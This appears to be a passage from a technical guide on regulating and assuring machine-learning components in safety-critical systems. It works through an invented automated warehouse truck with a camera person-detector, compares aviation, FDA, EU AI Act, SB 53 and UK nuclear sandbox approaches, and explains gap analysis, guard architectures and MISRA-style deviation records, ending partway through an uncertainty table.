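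An alternative means of compliance changes how an applicant shows that a design meets a rule, but not the rule itself. When the rule does not suit the technology, EASA and the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design with a novel or unusual feature. Under 14 CFR 21.16, the FAA's special conditions must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and EASA's certification rules are similar.

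A manufacturer with an ML component could need both a special condition, which sets out what the component must achieve, and an agreed means of compliance, which specifies the evidence required. In the Collins Aerospace project, the FAA settled the evidence for a small neural network by approving an Issue Paper. The applicant must still prove compliance, but it learns what is required before it finishes the work. A firm arguing an ALARP case from first principles often has no such agreement.

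### American medical devices and California's SB 53

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of recognised consensus standards for medical devices. Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer may declare that its device conforms to one of these standards to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The section also lets the manufacturer submit other data instead, which the FDA reviews before the device goes on sale. A declaration reduces the paperwork but is not enough for the whole application. For example, a device's conformity to an electrical safety standard does not show whether its diagnoses are right.

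If a device of low or moderate risk is too new to compare with one already on the market, the manufacturer can use the FDA's De Novo process. The FDA decides whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and can set "special controls" that bind later devices of the same type. In 2018 it used this process to authorize IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The special controls gave later manufacturers of such software published requirements, including clinical performance data, that IDx-DR's manufacturer had lacked.

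California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not equivalence with any standard. It applies chiefly to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not specify which standards count or require developers to adopt any particular one.

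A developer could therefore comply with this provision by writing that it follows its own method because it considers the available standards inadequate. But SB 53 also requires each developer to follow its published framework. A developer that promises a type of test and then skips it has broken the law, even if no other developer runs that test. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

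### Who has to convince whom

| Regime | What the deviating developer must show | Reviewer | What becomes public | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British health and safety law | Risk is ALARP, usually with protection equivalent to RGP | Regulator's inspectors; a court if there is a prosecution | Often little unless a case reaches court | Before operation on nuclear sites; elsewhere often after an inspection or accident |
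| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system meets the Act's requirements directly | Provider or notified body, then national authorities | A database entry for many systems, but not the technical file | Before sale |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Alternative adequate means of compliance | European Commission | No general duty to publish the argument | No approval needed before release |
| Aviation | Compliance with the rule, or equivalent safety under a special condition | Aviation authority | Special conditions, but rarely the applicant's evidence | Before approval |
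| FDA | The same legal requirements, met with other data | FDA | Summaries of many decisions | Before sale |
| SB 53 | Its approach to standards, and compliance with its own framework | No routine approval; Attorney General enforces | The framework, with permitted redactions | Published framework, reviewed at least yearly |

The developer has to justify a deviation in every regime except SB 53, under which the state would have to prove a violation. For the truck's operator, the timing of the review may matter more. No inspector has to approve its safety argument before the truck starts work, so a weak argument could go unread until somebody is hurt. An aircraft manufacturer or a maker of a novel medical device would learn of a weakness earlier, but would have to wait for approval.

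Even under the AI Act, some assessors are more independent than others. A provider that assesses its own high-risk system has an interest in passing it. The Commission is independent of the companies that build general-purpose models, but it organised the drafting of the code of practice, so it might be inclined to treat the code as the standard for judging any alternative.

Publishing decisions about novel cases helps the next developer as well as the public. Other companies can read the FDA's special controls and aviation's special conditions to see how one company's case was handled. An unpublished Issue Paper settles the question for one applicant, but the rest of the industry learns little about what evidence was enough. SB 53 requires the most disclosure, but nobody has to assess whether a framework is any good before a developer uses it.

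### Prescriptive or goal-setting rules

Prescriptive rules specify what a firm must do, such as testing a brake every month, while goal-setting rules specify what it must achieve and leave the method open. British health and safety law relies heavily on goal-setting rules, and most of the regimes above mix both kinds.

Prescriptive rules make compliance predictable. A small firm without safety specialists can follow them, and an inspector can easily check whether it has. Under goal-setting rules, neither can clearly tell when the firm has done enough. In the consultations for *Ways of Working*, nuclear firms told the UK government that it was hard to know when "enough evidence is enough", and that they sometimes made overcautious decisions as a result. Fingleton found regulators willing to call a case "not good enough" but unwilling to describe a good one. ML developers have less precedent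 to draw on, so they can expect more of this uncertainty.

But whoever writes a prescriptive rule has to know what to prescribe. A law requiring full code coverage would do little to make the truck's neural network safer, and there is no agreed basis for a legal limit on its miss rate. Rules are also slow to amend, and firms that have built systems to satisfy a bad rule have a reason to defend it.

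ONR concluded from its 2026 project that Britain's goal-setting framework is suitable for AI. This is modest evidence, because the regulator was assessing its own regime using two mock applications. A stronger argument is that goals let a capable team avoid precautions that do little good. For example, Fingleton reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection on a new facility. But the Establishment had the expertise to win that argument, whereas a site operator who buys a truck with a camera model may depend on the supplier for every technical claim.

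The Fingleton review considered a compromise, a "safe harbour" in which any radiation dose below a fixed level would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred government directions that would presume very low risks to be ALARP unless there were compelling reasons to the contrary. Ministers turned first to an expert panel, due to report by June 2026. Wangmo reported that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September. Officials find it difficult to draw such a line even in nuclear power, which has decades of data on radiation, and a safe harbour for missed pedestrians would be harder still to define.

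Goal-setting rules are the better basis while ML practice is immature, provided that the law or the regulator also prescribes the few practices that nearly everyone accepts, such as using independent test data and stating the operating domain. An inspector can check both without being an expert in neural networks, and requiring them is unlikely to block a better method later, whereas requiring a particular architecture or coverage measure could well do so.

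Goals can still become prescriptions. Fingleton found that the latest plant's safety case tends to raise expectations for the next one, even when risk has not clearly increased. Because so few ML systems have been accepted, the first approved person detector could easily become the minimum for all later ones, including those on slower vehicles or emptier sites. A regulator can guard against this by publishing its reasons for accepting a system, so that the next team can tell which precautions were relevant only to that system.

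## Finding where standards stop applying

Existing standards still cover most of a system that uses machine learning. Before a team can defend a deviation from them, it has to know which specific requirements it isn't meeting. A gap analysis records, clause by clause, which parts of the standards suit the system, which don't, and what the team will do about the ones that don't.

### The four steps

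The team starts by listing the standards that apply. *AI at work* (2021) sets out three layers of machinery standards: type A covers basic safety, type B covers groups of safety matters, and type C covers one kind of machine. The paper singles out two type B standards for control systems beneath IEC 61508, namely IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. The invented truck's team would list IEC 61508, both of these type B standards, and any type C standard for industrial trucks.

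Next, the team marks each clause as applicable, adaptable or inapplicable. It can follow an applicable clause as written. With an adaptable clause, it keeps the intention but changes the method. A clause is inapplicable if following it is impossible or would prove nothing. The second case is easy to forget. For example, the team could measure code coverage on the truck's neural network, but the result would prove nothing. The team should also mark the clauses separately for each component, because a clause that makes no sense for the camera model may suit the brake controller.

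The team then writes down the purpose of each inapplicable clause. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) does this for two tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which it reads as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. AI may make it harder to achieve correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. A team that knows these reasons can deal with them one at a time. The truck's frozen model is predictable only in that it normally gives the same answer for the same frame, and it is not simple. The team should still check the tables itself, because they date from before deep learning became the main approach to image recognition, and their drafters may have had a narrower use of AI in mind.

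According to the same paper, ISO 26262 allows AI only by not mentioning it. Such gaps are easy to miss because there is no clause to mark as inapplicable.

Finally, the team chooses a response to each gap and records it.

A gap analysis starts from existing standards, so it finds old clauses that don't fit the new technology but misses new hazards that no clause anticipates. For example, no clause about wiring or code would lead the truck's team to ask whether drivers will watch the road less closely. The team therefore also needs a fresh hazard analysis. The IET suggests including a data scientist in it, who may recognise failure modes that the others have never seen.

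### The truck's gaps

The table below applies the steps to the invented truck. The first column paraphrases typical requirements of functional safety standards.

| Requirement | Brake and controller | Camera model | Purpose | Response for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specify the safety function fully | Applicable | Adaptable | Lets a tester tell right behaviour from wrong | Specify distances, speeds, light and postures; list hard cases, such as legs behind a pallet |
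| Trace requirements into code | Applicable | Inapplicable | Finds requirements that nobody implemented | Trace each requirement to training pictures and to separate test pictures |
| Measure code coverage | Applicable | Inapplicable | Finds behaviour that nobody tested | Count the test pictures for each combination of conditions |
| Reassess the system after a change | Applicable | Adaptable | Stops a change from introducing faults | Freeze the model; test each new version in full on fresh pictures |
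| Avoid AI at SIL 2 and above | No conflict | Conflict if the brake needs SIL 2 | Keeps behaviour predictable and testable | Put any SIL 2 function in equipment without ML |
| Show that dangerous failures stay below the SIL's limit | Applicable | Inapplicable | Keeps the remaining risk tolerable | Claim nothing for the model; lower the speed, separate people from trucks or add a scanner |

Most of the brake and controller column is ordinary engineering, which is typical. Some responses in the last column are stronger than others. Counting test pictures serves much the same purpose as code coverage, because both show what nobody has tested. Tracing a requirement to a folder of pictures is weaker, because it shows only that the developers tried to teach the model about crouching people. They need the tests to find out whether it learned.

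The last row is the hardest. The SIL's limit still applies to the automatic brake as a whole, but there is no accepted way to estimate the model's share of the failures. Better paperwork won't fix that, so the team has to change the truck or the site.

Clauses marked "adaptable" need the most scrutiny, because a team in a hurry can give almost any clause that mark. An assessor can ask what the team changed and whether the new method would catch the same mistakes as the original. If nobody can answer, the clause should be marked "inapplicable".

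### Three responses, in order

The IET draws an order of responses from ISO/IEC TR 5469:

1. Apply the existing functional safety standards if possible, at least to the parts of the system that suit them.
2. Where that isn't possible, identify the safety principles behind the standards, meet them by other means and justify the equivalence in the safety argument.
3. If that isn't possible either, restrict the AI to areas that don't affect safety.

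Existing standards apply to more of an ML system than many people expect. According to the IET, developers can assure even a neural network's learning algorithm conventionally, because it is ordinary code that adjusts numbers by a fixed rule. The difficulty is in assuring the numbers the algorithm produces.

The IET cites an approach that builds on DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, as an example of meeting a principle by other means. Developers of conventional software write low-level requirements, detailed enough to turn directly into code, and reviewers check them. Developers of an ML component have training data instead, so the approach sets similar conditions for the data. The data should reflect the intent of the higher-level requirements, contain no unintended bias and include stressful but realistic inputs as well as routine ones. Labels should also be consistent, so that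 the same type of item never has two different labels. If one annotator draws a box around a pair of legs behind a pallet and another ignores them, the truck's training set is inconsistent, much like a specification with two conflicting requirements.

Reviewing the data achieves only part of what the conventional review does. A programmer who has a sound requirement can write code that follows it, and a colleague can check the code line by line. Sound data give no such assurance about the finished model. The team therefore has to state in its written equivalence argument which part of the original purpose its substitute meets and where the rest of the evidence will come from.

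Developers can keep AI from affecting safety without removing it from the system. The IET's suggestions include adding a safeguarding layer around the AI, having humans oversee it, and using it only for decision support or offline supervision.

This order suits a team that has already decided where to use ML. A team still designing the system should consider the third response first. The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, points out that engineering standards favour the simplest suitable technology, and that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. Moving a model out of a safety function is easy while the system is still on paper, but after two years of collecting pictures, a team will be much keener to find an equivalence argument that works.

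### Using TR 5469's classes and levels

TR 5469's three classes of technology roughly match the three responses. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs an argument that additional methods are adequate, and Class III cannot be used for safety-related functions.

The usage levels run from A1, where a safety function acts automatically on the AI's output, to D, where the AI can't affect the safety function. A team that can't change a model's class may still be able to change its usage level by redesigning the surrounding system.

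*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how this works at level D. The AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system, built on a conventional safety logic solver, performs the safety function. The designers place the AI at level D because it belongs to the wider safety-related system but has no part in the shutdown.

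The classification depends on where the designers draw the boundary of the safety function. If the forecast wrongly shows a room as clear, the shutdown system still works, but an operator may walk in. Level D is right as long as the safety case doesn't rely on the operator's decisions for protection. If it does, the AI indirectly affects safety and belongs at level C or higher.

A laser scanner could justify moving the invented truck's model from A1 to level C. Level D would be hard to justify while the model can still apply the brakes, since a sudden stop for a shadow could hurt the driver. The team could have the model switch on a warning light instead of braking, but would then have to consider whether drivers had come to rely on the light.

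### How architecture shrinks the gap

Architecture here means how the ML component connects to the rest of the system. It can shrink the gap by moving a safety claim from a component that nobody can fully assure to one that engineers know how to assess.

The simplest method is to limit the model's output. If every output that can reach the machine is safe, it matters much less which one the model produces. In another invented example, a second model on the truck calculates the most energy-efficient speed, and a conventional speed limiter caps the truck at 8 km/h near the loading bay. Even if the model outputs 40 km/h there, the truck stays within the cap. The team then needs strong evidence for the limiter and only modest evidence for the model. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe this as placing trust in the wider architecture instead of in the AI component.

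A guard can also use more information about the situation. The IET describes a "safety jacket", a layer of fixed rules that stops the AI from acting outside safe limits. For example, a guard that keeps an autopilot inside a boundary needs its own source of position data so that it doesn't repeat the autopilot's errors.

Independent monitors look for signs that the ML component has stopped working properly. A watchdog on the truck could check that camera frames arrive on time and aren't black or frozen. When it finds a fault, the truck needs a fallback that uses no ML, such as slowing to walking pace and telling the driver that automatic braking is off. Engineers can specify and test both the watchdog and the fallback under existing standards.

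These measures have costs of their own. The IET warns that AI can increase the number of times a conventional safety system has to act. Suppose a guard fails on one demand in 1,000. If it has to act once a year, the average time between failures to protect is 1,000 years. If an erratic model calls on it once a week, the average falls to

1,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 19 years,

even though the guard is exactly as reliable as before. The guard also no longer counts as a low-demand function under IEC 61508, so the team would have to assess it against a limit on failures per hour.

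### When a guard fails to help

A guard can't help if it has to solve the same perception problem as the model, as it would for the truck's main model. That model reports either "person" or "no person", and neither answer is dangerous in itself. "No person" is correct for almost every frame of the working day and is dangerous only when somebody is there. To recognize those cases, the guard would have to detect people itself.

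The watchdog doesn't solve this, because nothing is broken when the model misses a crouching worker.

The team could add a second person detector and brake if either one reports somebody. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss only one person in a million. But two models that learned from similar pictures are likely to find the same people difficult. Engineers often describe this with a common-cause fraction β, the share of failures that affect both devices at once. With a miss rate *p* for each detector, the chance that both miss is roughly

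βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If β is 10%, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about one in 10,000. The second detector cuts misses by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and nearly all the remaining misses are shared by both detectors. β is a guess until somebody tests both models on the same difficult cases.

A laser scanner avoids the problem because it detects any solid object in the way, including people, without having to recognise what it is. Guards for perception systems generally have to work like this, replacing a difficult judgement with a cruder one that errs on the safe side. The scanner causes extra stops as a result, so it can't serve as the guard at a site that can't tolerate them.

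The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) accept that there may be cases where conventional technology can't intervene in time to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and others where the consequences would be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify. They leave open whether better analysis techniques will change this. Meanwhile, a team facing either case can reduce the harm a failure would do, narrow the conditions of use, or decide not to use ML for the task.

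### The control-room example and the four regions

The three regulators' paper gives an example of a gap analysis in which a nuclear operator wants to put an AI system in a control room to help reactor operators make decisions. No standard covers this. A regulator could still reasonably expect the nuclear operator to find the nearest standards and guidance, which exist for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying systems by importance to safety. An annex lists typical candidates, including IEC 61771 on checking the design of a main control room and IEC 61226 on classifying functions and systems.

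The gap analysis then shows where the AI's unusual features prevent the operator from applying existing standards. The operator finds a way to manage the remaining risk, perhaps by using AI-based techniques to learn how the system could fail, or by adding conventional equipment that the standards fully cover. The example does not include a worked list of clauses, and the regulators state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance.

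The paper also sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people:

| | People make the decisions, with help from AI | AI acts with limited or no human involvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1: may allow more flexibility in deployment | Region 2: less time for people to correct a fault |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can check the output first, and must do so robustly | Region 4: the AI must work, or something more robust must limit its failures |

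Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether somebody can check the output in the time available. An AI tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in region 3, because the engineers can spend a week checking its suggestions if they need to. The truck belongs in region 4, because it travels four metres in the second the driver spends thinking. Region 3 still carries risk, because an error that the checkers miss can stay hidden for years and can affect every reactor that uses the tool.

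Placing a system in the chart requires considering its indirect effects, as one of the regulators' examples shows. An AI system studies maintenance records for a power station's turbine and recommends dropping some of the work. This could increase risk, even though the use looks low-significance because the turbine is not a safety system. Less maintenance could cause more false turbine trips, which shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its protection system, just as the erratic model places extra demands on its guard.

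The chart is simpler than TR 5469's scheme and leaves out the type of technology. It works well for deciding how much scrutiny a proposal needs. TR 5469 is more useful to a team that wants to know which standards it can still use.

### The 2023 sandbox

ONR has tried this kind of reasoning in two regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone seeks permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, described the pilot in *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* (2023). Neither sandbox report is a formal regulatory position.

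The participants chose two applications, and Adelard wrote a mock safety, security and environment case. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Four claims supported it:

- The requirements are sufficiently defined.
- A system that satisfies them is acceptable.
- The system meets them initially.
- The system will go on meeting them.

A workshop picked the four most difficult topics for each application. Smaller groups then asked what evidence each topic would need and whether it would stop the system from going into use.

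#### Structural integrity

In the first application, AI would help find defects in plant structures before the structures fail. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, find about 90% of the defects. The AI could advise the panel that decides what to do, make decisions that people can review, or monitor the plant continuously and decide without review.

An AI adviser recommends things to inspect, while an AI supervisor can also prevent an inspection. The same model could do both jobs with the same accuracy, but the gap in the standards is wider for the supervisor. If an adviser misses a crack, the planned inspection still goes ahead and may find it, whereas a supervisor may have cancelled that inspection.

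Participants doubted that developers could train the system to notice when its own camera or lighting had failed, and they recommended non-AI protection against such failures. A separate workshop discussed how the use of ML should vary with the importance of a structure. ML could inform automated processes for the least important structures, but ONR considered it difficult to use ML as a primary argument in a safety case for the most important ones, though it might show how conservative the existing safety margins are.

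#### The robotic glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which technicians handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. In the second application, robot arms would take over this work with highly radioactive material. Either a person would control the arms remotely, with AI giving physical feedback to prevent collisions, or the AI would work by itself under remote supervision. The main hazards were a leak and injury to the operator.

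The group did not think it could put a reliability figure on the AI component. Earlier attempts to assign AI a safety integrity level had failed, and participants feared that a number would encourage the wrong behaviour. They looked instead at the rest of the system. For autonomous operation, the key change they identified was replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force a faulty arm could exert. Engineers can calculate the strength of a wall and the maximum force of an arm without knowing anything about neural networks. Designers could also use a weaker arm, or a system without AI that confirms each movement.

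A strong container wall is about as good as a guard can get because it doesn't have to detect anything, but it deals with only one of the ways the robot could cause trouble. It won't stop the arm from spilling material inside the container, so the group also suggested watching for unexpected dust or waste.

#### Assuming that the AI fails

For systems where an AI failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency recommend that the safety analysis set the AI component's probability of failure to 1 until better methods exist.

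For the invented truck, suppose again that one person an hour steps into its path, and that the team wants to stay within the upper limit for SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If the team could claim a 0.1% miss rate for the camera model, and if the scanner's misses were independent of the model's, the scanner could miss one person in 100:

1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

Under the regulators' rule the model's miss rate becomes 1, and the scanner may miss only one person in 100,000:

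1 × 1 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁵.

The rule makes the scanner's limit a thousand times stricter. It almost certainly understates the model's performance, since the model does detect most people. But it keeps the team from relying on a figure that could change with the weather, and it shows at once whether the rest of the system can support the safety case. If the scanner can't meet the stricter limit, the truck's safety depends on the model, even if the safety case is written as though it doesn't.

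#### Other findings

Participants thought that if a company moves an existing model to a new use, it should assume the old training data are inadequate unless it can show otherwise. Tests that a manufacturer would normally run at the factory may have to take place on site, because lighting and temperature can change how a model performs. The group also thought good practice may be lacking for inspecting, maintaining and testing AI systems in service. They concluded that continuously learning systems would be unlikely to be justifiable in any safety operation.

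The hardest topics differed between the two applications. ONR and the Environment Agency take this as a sign that principles suit AI better than detailed rules. Two cases are weak evidence for that, although the truck's table also supports it, since several of its responses would make no sense for a glovebox.

### The 2025–2026 sandbox

The second project applied the same method in more detail to two uses of computer vision, weld inspection and nuclear waste. ONR's report shows where some of the gaps remain.

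In the first application, ML examines X-ray images of welds. One component separates films with defects from clear ones, and another classifies each defect as serious or not. A qualified radiographer reviews the films flagged as having serious defects but only samples the rest, so the radiographer may never see a serious defect that the model misses. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting a serious defect, with 95% confidence. A model meets this target if it is tested on 29 serious defects and finds them all, because a model that detected only 90% would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A model that meets the target could still miss one serious defect in ten, so the safety case has to rely on other layers of protection against leaks.

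The developers train and test the models only on pictures of defects, so the tests are little help in estimating how often the system would reject a sound weld. Such false alarms matter because they lead to unnecessary rework. ONR advises developers to weigh false alarms against misses when they write the requirements.

The second application concerns nuclear waste. One version films drops of radioactive sludge, measures how they deform and advises an operator how full to make a storage container. The provisional target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly, which seems reasonable because qualified staff make the final decision. Another version visually identifies particular items in mixed waste. It detects about 80% of them, while the existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place. A gamma detector without AI then checks the radioactivity of the items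 the model identified.

The gamma detector measures radioactivity directly and doesn't need to recognise anything, so it avoids the shared-perception problem. But as ONR describes the arrangement, the detector checks only the items the model has picked out. It would catch a harmless item the model had wrongly selected, but might miss a radioactive one the model had overlooked. The operators would also need to scan the remaining items, or show that another step does.

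ONR's technical findings include several that affect how a team fills its gaps:

- Each application will probably need its own evidence framework for now, in proportion to the system's role and risk.
- If the requirements are incomplete, the risk assessment has no clear reference point, and it becomes harder to say what counts as a failure.
- Models that do a single task after supervised training can be easier to validate. A person can check a marked defect on an X-ray more readily than the output of a general-purpose generative model.
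- Examples of failure may be scarce because manufacturing is good. Developers should decide early whether data from elsewhere, or synthetic data, are suitable.
- People and AI need clearly defined roles and limits on what each may decide. Too much trust leads to errors, and too little wastes the benefit.
- Early operation can show which extra controls are unnecessary, if the designers have left room to remove them. This is one reason for phased use.

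The industry has strong reasons to want these systems. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns the sites concerned, estimates that automatic sorting could save more than £400 million. Operators also supplied the examples, and the findings come from workshops on mock cases, not trials of working systems. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years before ONR's pilot, told ONR to expect a high failure rate. Neither nuclear project rejected an application outright, but that may reflect the early stage of the proposals more than their chances of approval.

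Suppliers hold much of the information needed for a gap analysis. ONR expects nuclear operators to act as "intelligent customers", with enough expertise to judge what they are buying and how it could fail, because they remain legally accountable for it. The truck's operator doesn't have comparable engineering expertise, but it could ask the manufacturer for the gap analysis before signing the contract. If the manufacturer has never done one, the operator will have to fill in the camera model's column itself, probably without access to the training data.

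## Writing the justification for a deviation

After a gap analysis, a team has a list of clauses that it doesn't intend to follow. For each one it writes a deviation record, a short document that explains the decision to people who weren't involved, such as an assessor, a customer or an engineer who inherits the system years later. ML has no settled form for this record, but programmers of conventional critical software have used one for years, and most of it applies to ML.

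### The MISRA precedent

MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, component suppliers and engineering consultancies, publishes coding guidelines for C and C++, both of which allow code that is easy to get wrong. MISRA (2020) divides the guidelines into three categories. Programmers may never break a mandatory guideline, may break a required one only with an approved deviation, and may break an advisory one without formal approval as long as they identify where they did so.

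A MISRA deviation record names the guideline, describes when breaking it is acceptable, gives the reason and the technical background, and sets out precautions. It must also let a reviewer find every place in the code where the deviation applies. For common situations, customer and supplier can agree in advance on a "deviation permit", which supplies much of the record's text. Bao Project's *MISRA Compliance* still allows reviewers to demand a full record when a case is more complex than those the permit was written for. ML teams have few recurring cases to write permits for, so they should expect to write most records in full.

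MISRA's guidance includes a complete example from a vehicle project. One rule bars programmers from storing the result of a calculation in a wider type than its inputs, because readers may misjudge how wide the calculation itself is. The project multiplies two 16-bit numbers into a 32-bit result about 10,000 times a second. To comply, the programmers would first convert the numbers to 32 bits, but their compiler would then replace a one-cycle instruction with a routine that takes up to 100 cycles. Both versions give the same answer, but the slower one could make the software miss its deadlines and the vehicle exceed a legal limit on emissions. The engineers explain why they rejected a faster clock, another processor, another compiler and a rewritten routine. The software team leader signed the request, and the engineering director approved it a month later.

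At the processor's 25 MHz, 100 cycles take 4 microseconds, and the deadline is 10 microseconds. The engineers presumably had to fit other work into the same time, but even this exemplary record doesn't give the total, which a careful assessor would ask for.

### What a record contains

A record for an ML system needs eight entries:

1. the practice, and what it is for
2. why the team isn't following it, and for which parts of the system
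3. what the team does instead
4. the evidence that the alternative serves the same purpose
5. what remains uncertain
6. compensating measures, which limit the harm if the team turns out to be wrong
7. who approved the deviation
8. the events that would reopen the decision

A team that misunderstands why a practice exists will choose a substitute that serves the wrong purpose. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) proposes labelling each MISRA C guideline with the reason for it, partly to help programmers decide whether to comply or deviate.

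MISRA's current list covers most of these entries. According to MathWorks' *Deviations Rationale for MISRA C Compliance*, the 2012 edition's list also included a demonstration of how safety is assured and the potential consequences of not conforming. Neither list has an entry for events that reopen the decision. This omission matters less for conventional code, which stays the same until somebody edits it. A deviation for an ML component can become unsound even if the model doesn't change, for example when the site issues new work clothes.

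The approver has to understand the technology and be free to refuse the deviation. MISRA requires a designated technical authority to consent, and expects the staff who approve deviations to be especially knowledgeable and experienced. A project manager who would miss a deadline by refusing a deviation has a strong reason not to examine it closely.

### Good and weak reasons

The clearest good reason for a deviation is that the practice cannot apply. The developers of Xen, open-source software that lets several operating systems share one computer, deviate from a MISRA rule against dead code, which is code whose removal would change nothing. Xen Project's *MISRA C deviations for Xen* explains that proving compliance is "generally impossible". The developers also consider what could go wrong. They rely on peer review to catch errors in the program's logic, and on timing tests to show that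 any remaining dead code slows the program only negligibly. An ML team that writes only "not applicable to neural networks" has given a reason for deviating but has not addressed what could go wrong.

A team may also have a better method. MISRA accepts a deviation that improves some other quality of the code, such as speed or ease of maintenance, provided that safety and security are no worse and the overall result is better. The multiplication example qualifies because the two versions give identical answers. ML teams can rarely show exact equivalence, so they need more evidence to call a substitute better.

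Following the practice can sometimes add risk. MISRA warns that rewriting code with a proven track record can introduce defects that outweigh the benefit of compliance. Retraining a well-tested model only to satisfy a new labelling convention would carry a similar risk.

Other common reasons are much weaker. MISRA rules out deviations that only suit the developer's convenience or that a reasonable alternative would make unnecessary. A late schedule explains why a team wants to skip a test but has no bearing on whether the truck will stop. A team can consider cost when comparing ways to control a risk, and British law allows this within limits, but if it rejects a control as too expensive, it also needs to estimate the risk. In the MISRA example, the engineers cite the $250,000 cost of changing the processor to reject that alternative, but they base their safety argument on the identical results.

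Pointing out that other companies do the same thing shows only that they took the same risk. MISRA says that even its own published permits are not automatically acceptable in a particular project. Another company's practice counts as evidence when the team can obtain the results and show that the two systems and sites are alike.

Some deviations depend on what people are assumed to know. The Xen Project sets aside one rule because all its developers and reviewers "can be safely assumed" to understand how C evaluates logical operators. This may well be true of a small group of specialists, but the assumption needs checking again whenever somebody joins. A truck record that relied on every driver knowing that the camera has trouble with low sun would be even weaker, since sites hire temporary drivers.

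### When there is no practice to deviate from

Sometimes the gap analysis finds no relevant clause. For example, no standard covers how to keep the truck's drivers attentive after an automatic brake is introduced. The record then starts from the hazard, because there is no existing practice whose purpose the team could use. The team lists where it looked, including other industries, to support its claim that no practice exists. It also records the options it considered and why it rejected them, instead of reasons for not following a clause.

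The hardest change is to the evidence. An equivalence argument needs an accepted baseline, and without one the team must either justify an absolute level of risk or choose a comparison. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that nobody ever formally certified. A claim that the AI is "no worse than before" is then only as good as the baseline. The truck's team could measure how promptly drivers brake on trucks without the camera, but those trucks might have been too dangerous. Equal averages could also hide a new danger for one group of workers, because a driver misses people when tired, while a model may miss the same crouching worker every time.

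Such a record should generally set narrower conditions of use and an earlier review than an ordinary deviation would, because the team has no older practice to help it notice what it has overlooked.

### A record for the invented truck

The truck's gap analysis proposed replacing code coverage of the camera model with a count of test pictures for each combination of conditions. The team's first draft of the record, with invented figures, might look like this:

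| Entry | First draft |
| --- | --- |
| Practice and purpose | Measure how much of the safety software the tests exercise, to find behaviour that nobody tested |
| Why not followed, and where | One frame runs almost all the network's code even if its weights are random, so the result would prove nothing. Applies to the trained model only; the controller and the code that runs the network keep ordinary code coverage |
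| Alternative | Test pictures for 36 combinations: three kinds of light (bright, overcast, low sun), two of weather (dry, rain), three postures (standing, crouching, carrying a load), and the person either in full view or partly hidden |
| Evidence | 30 pictures of each combination, 1,080 in all. The model found the person in 1,079, or 99.9% |
| Remaining uncertainty | Conditions outside the list |
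| Compensating measures | The driver watches the road and can brake |
| Approver | Project manager |
| Reopened by | Annual review |

The draft gives the right purpose and a good reason, and it limits the deviation to the one component that needs it. Many reviewers would probably accept it.

### The confidence argument

The draft is a small safety argument. Its claim is that the team has tested the model throughout its operating domain, and its evidence is the pictures and results. The reasoning that connects them is that a model which performs well in all 36 combinations has no large area of untested behaviour.

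A reader could accept all of this and still doubt the labels, or wonder who chose the 36 combinations. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, recommend answering such doubts in a separate confidence argument, an approach that Hawkins and others proposed in 2011. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, which sets out why the system is safe. Keeping the two separate prevents details about sampling and labels from obscuring the safety argument.

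The confidence argument attaches to three kinds of assertion:

- that the stated context is right, such as the description of the site
- that the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate
- that the claim really follows from the evidence

For each assertion, the team gives grounds for believing it, identifies the remaining doubts, and explains why they are small enough to accept. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues apply this to ML components in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They want a confidence argument for the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. In one of their examples, pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused failures before, so the team requires enough of them in the training set and analyses the data to show that they aren't under-represented.

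Burton and Herd also grade uncertainty, using a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the truck, it looks roughly like this:

| Level | Source of doubt | In the truck's record | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chance variation in the world | People appear in endlessly varied positions | Measuring the variation |
| 2 | Limited data | Only 30 pictures per combination | More tests |
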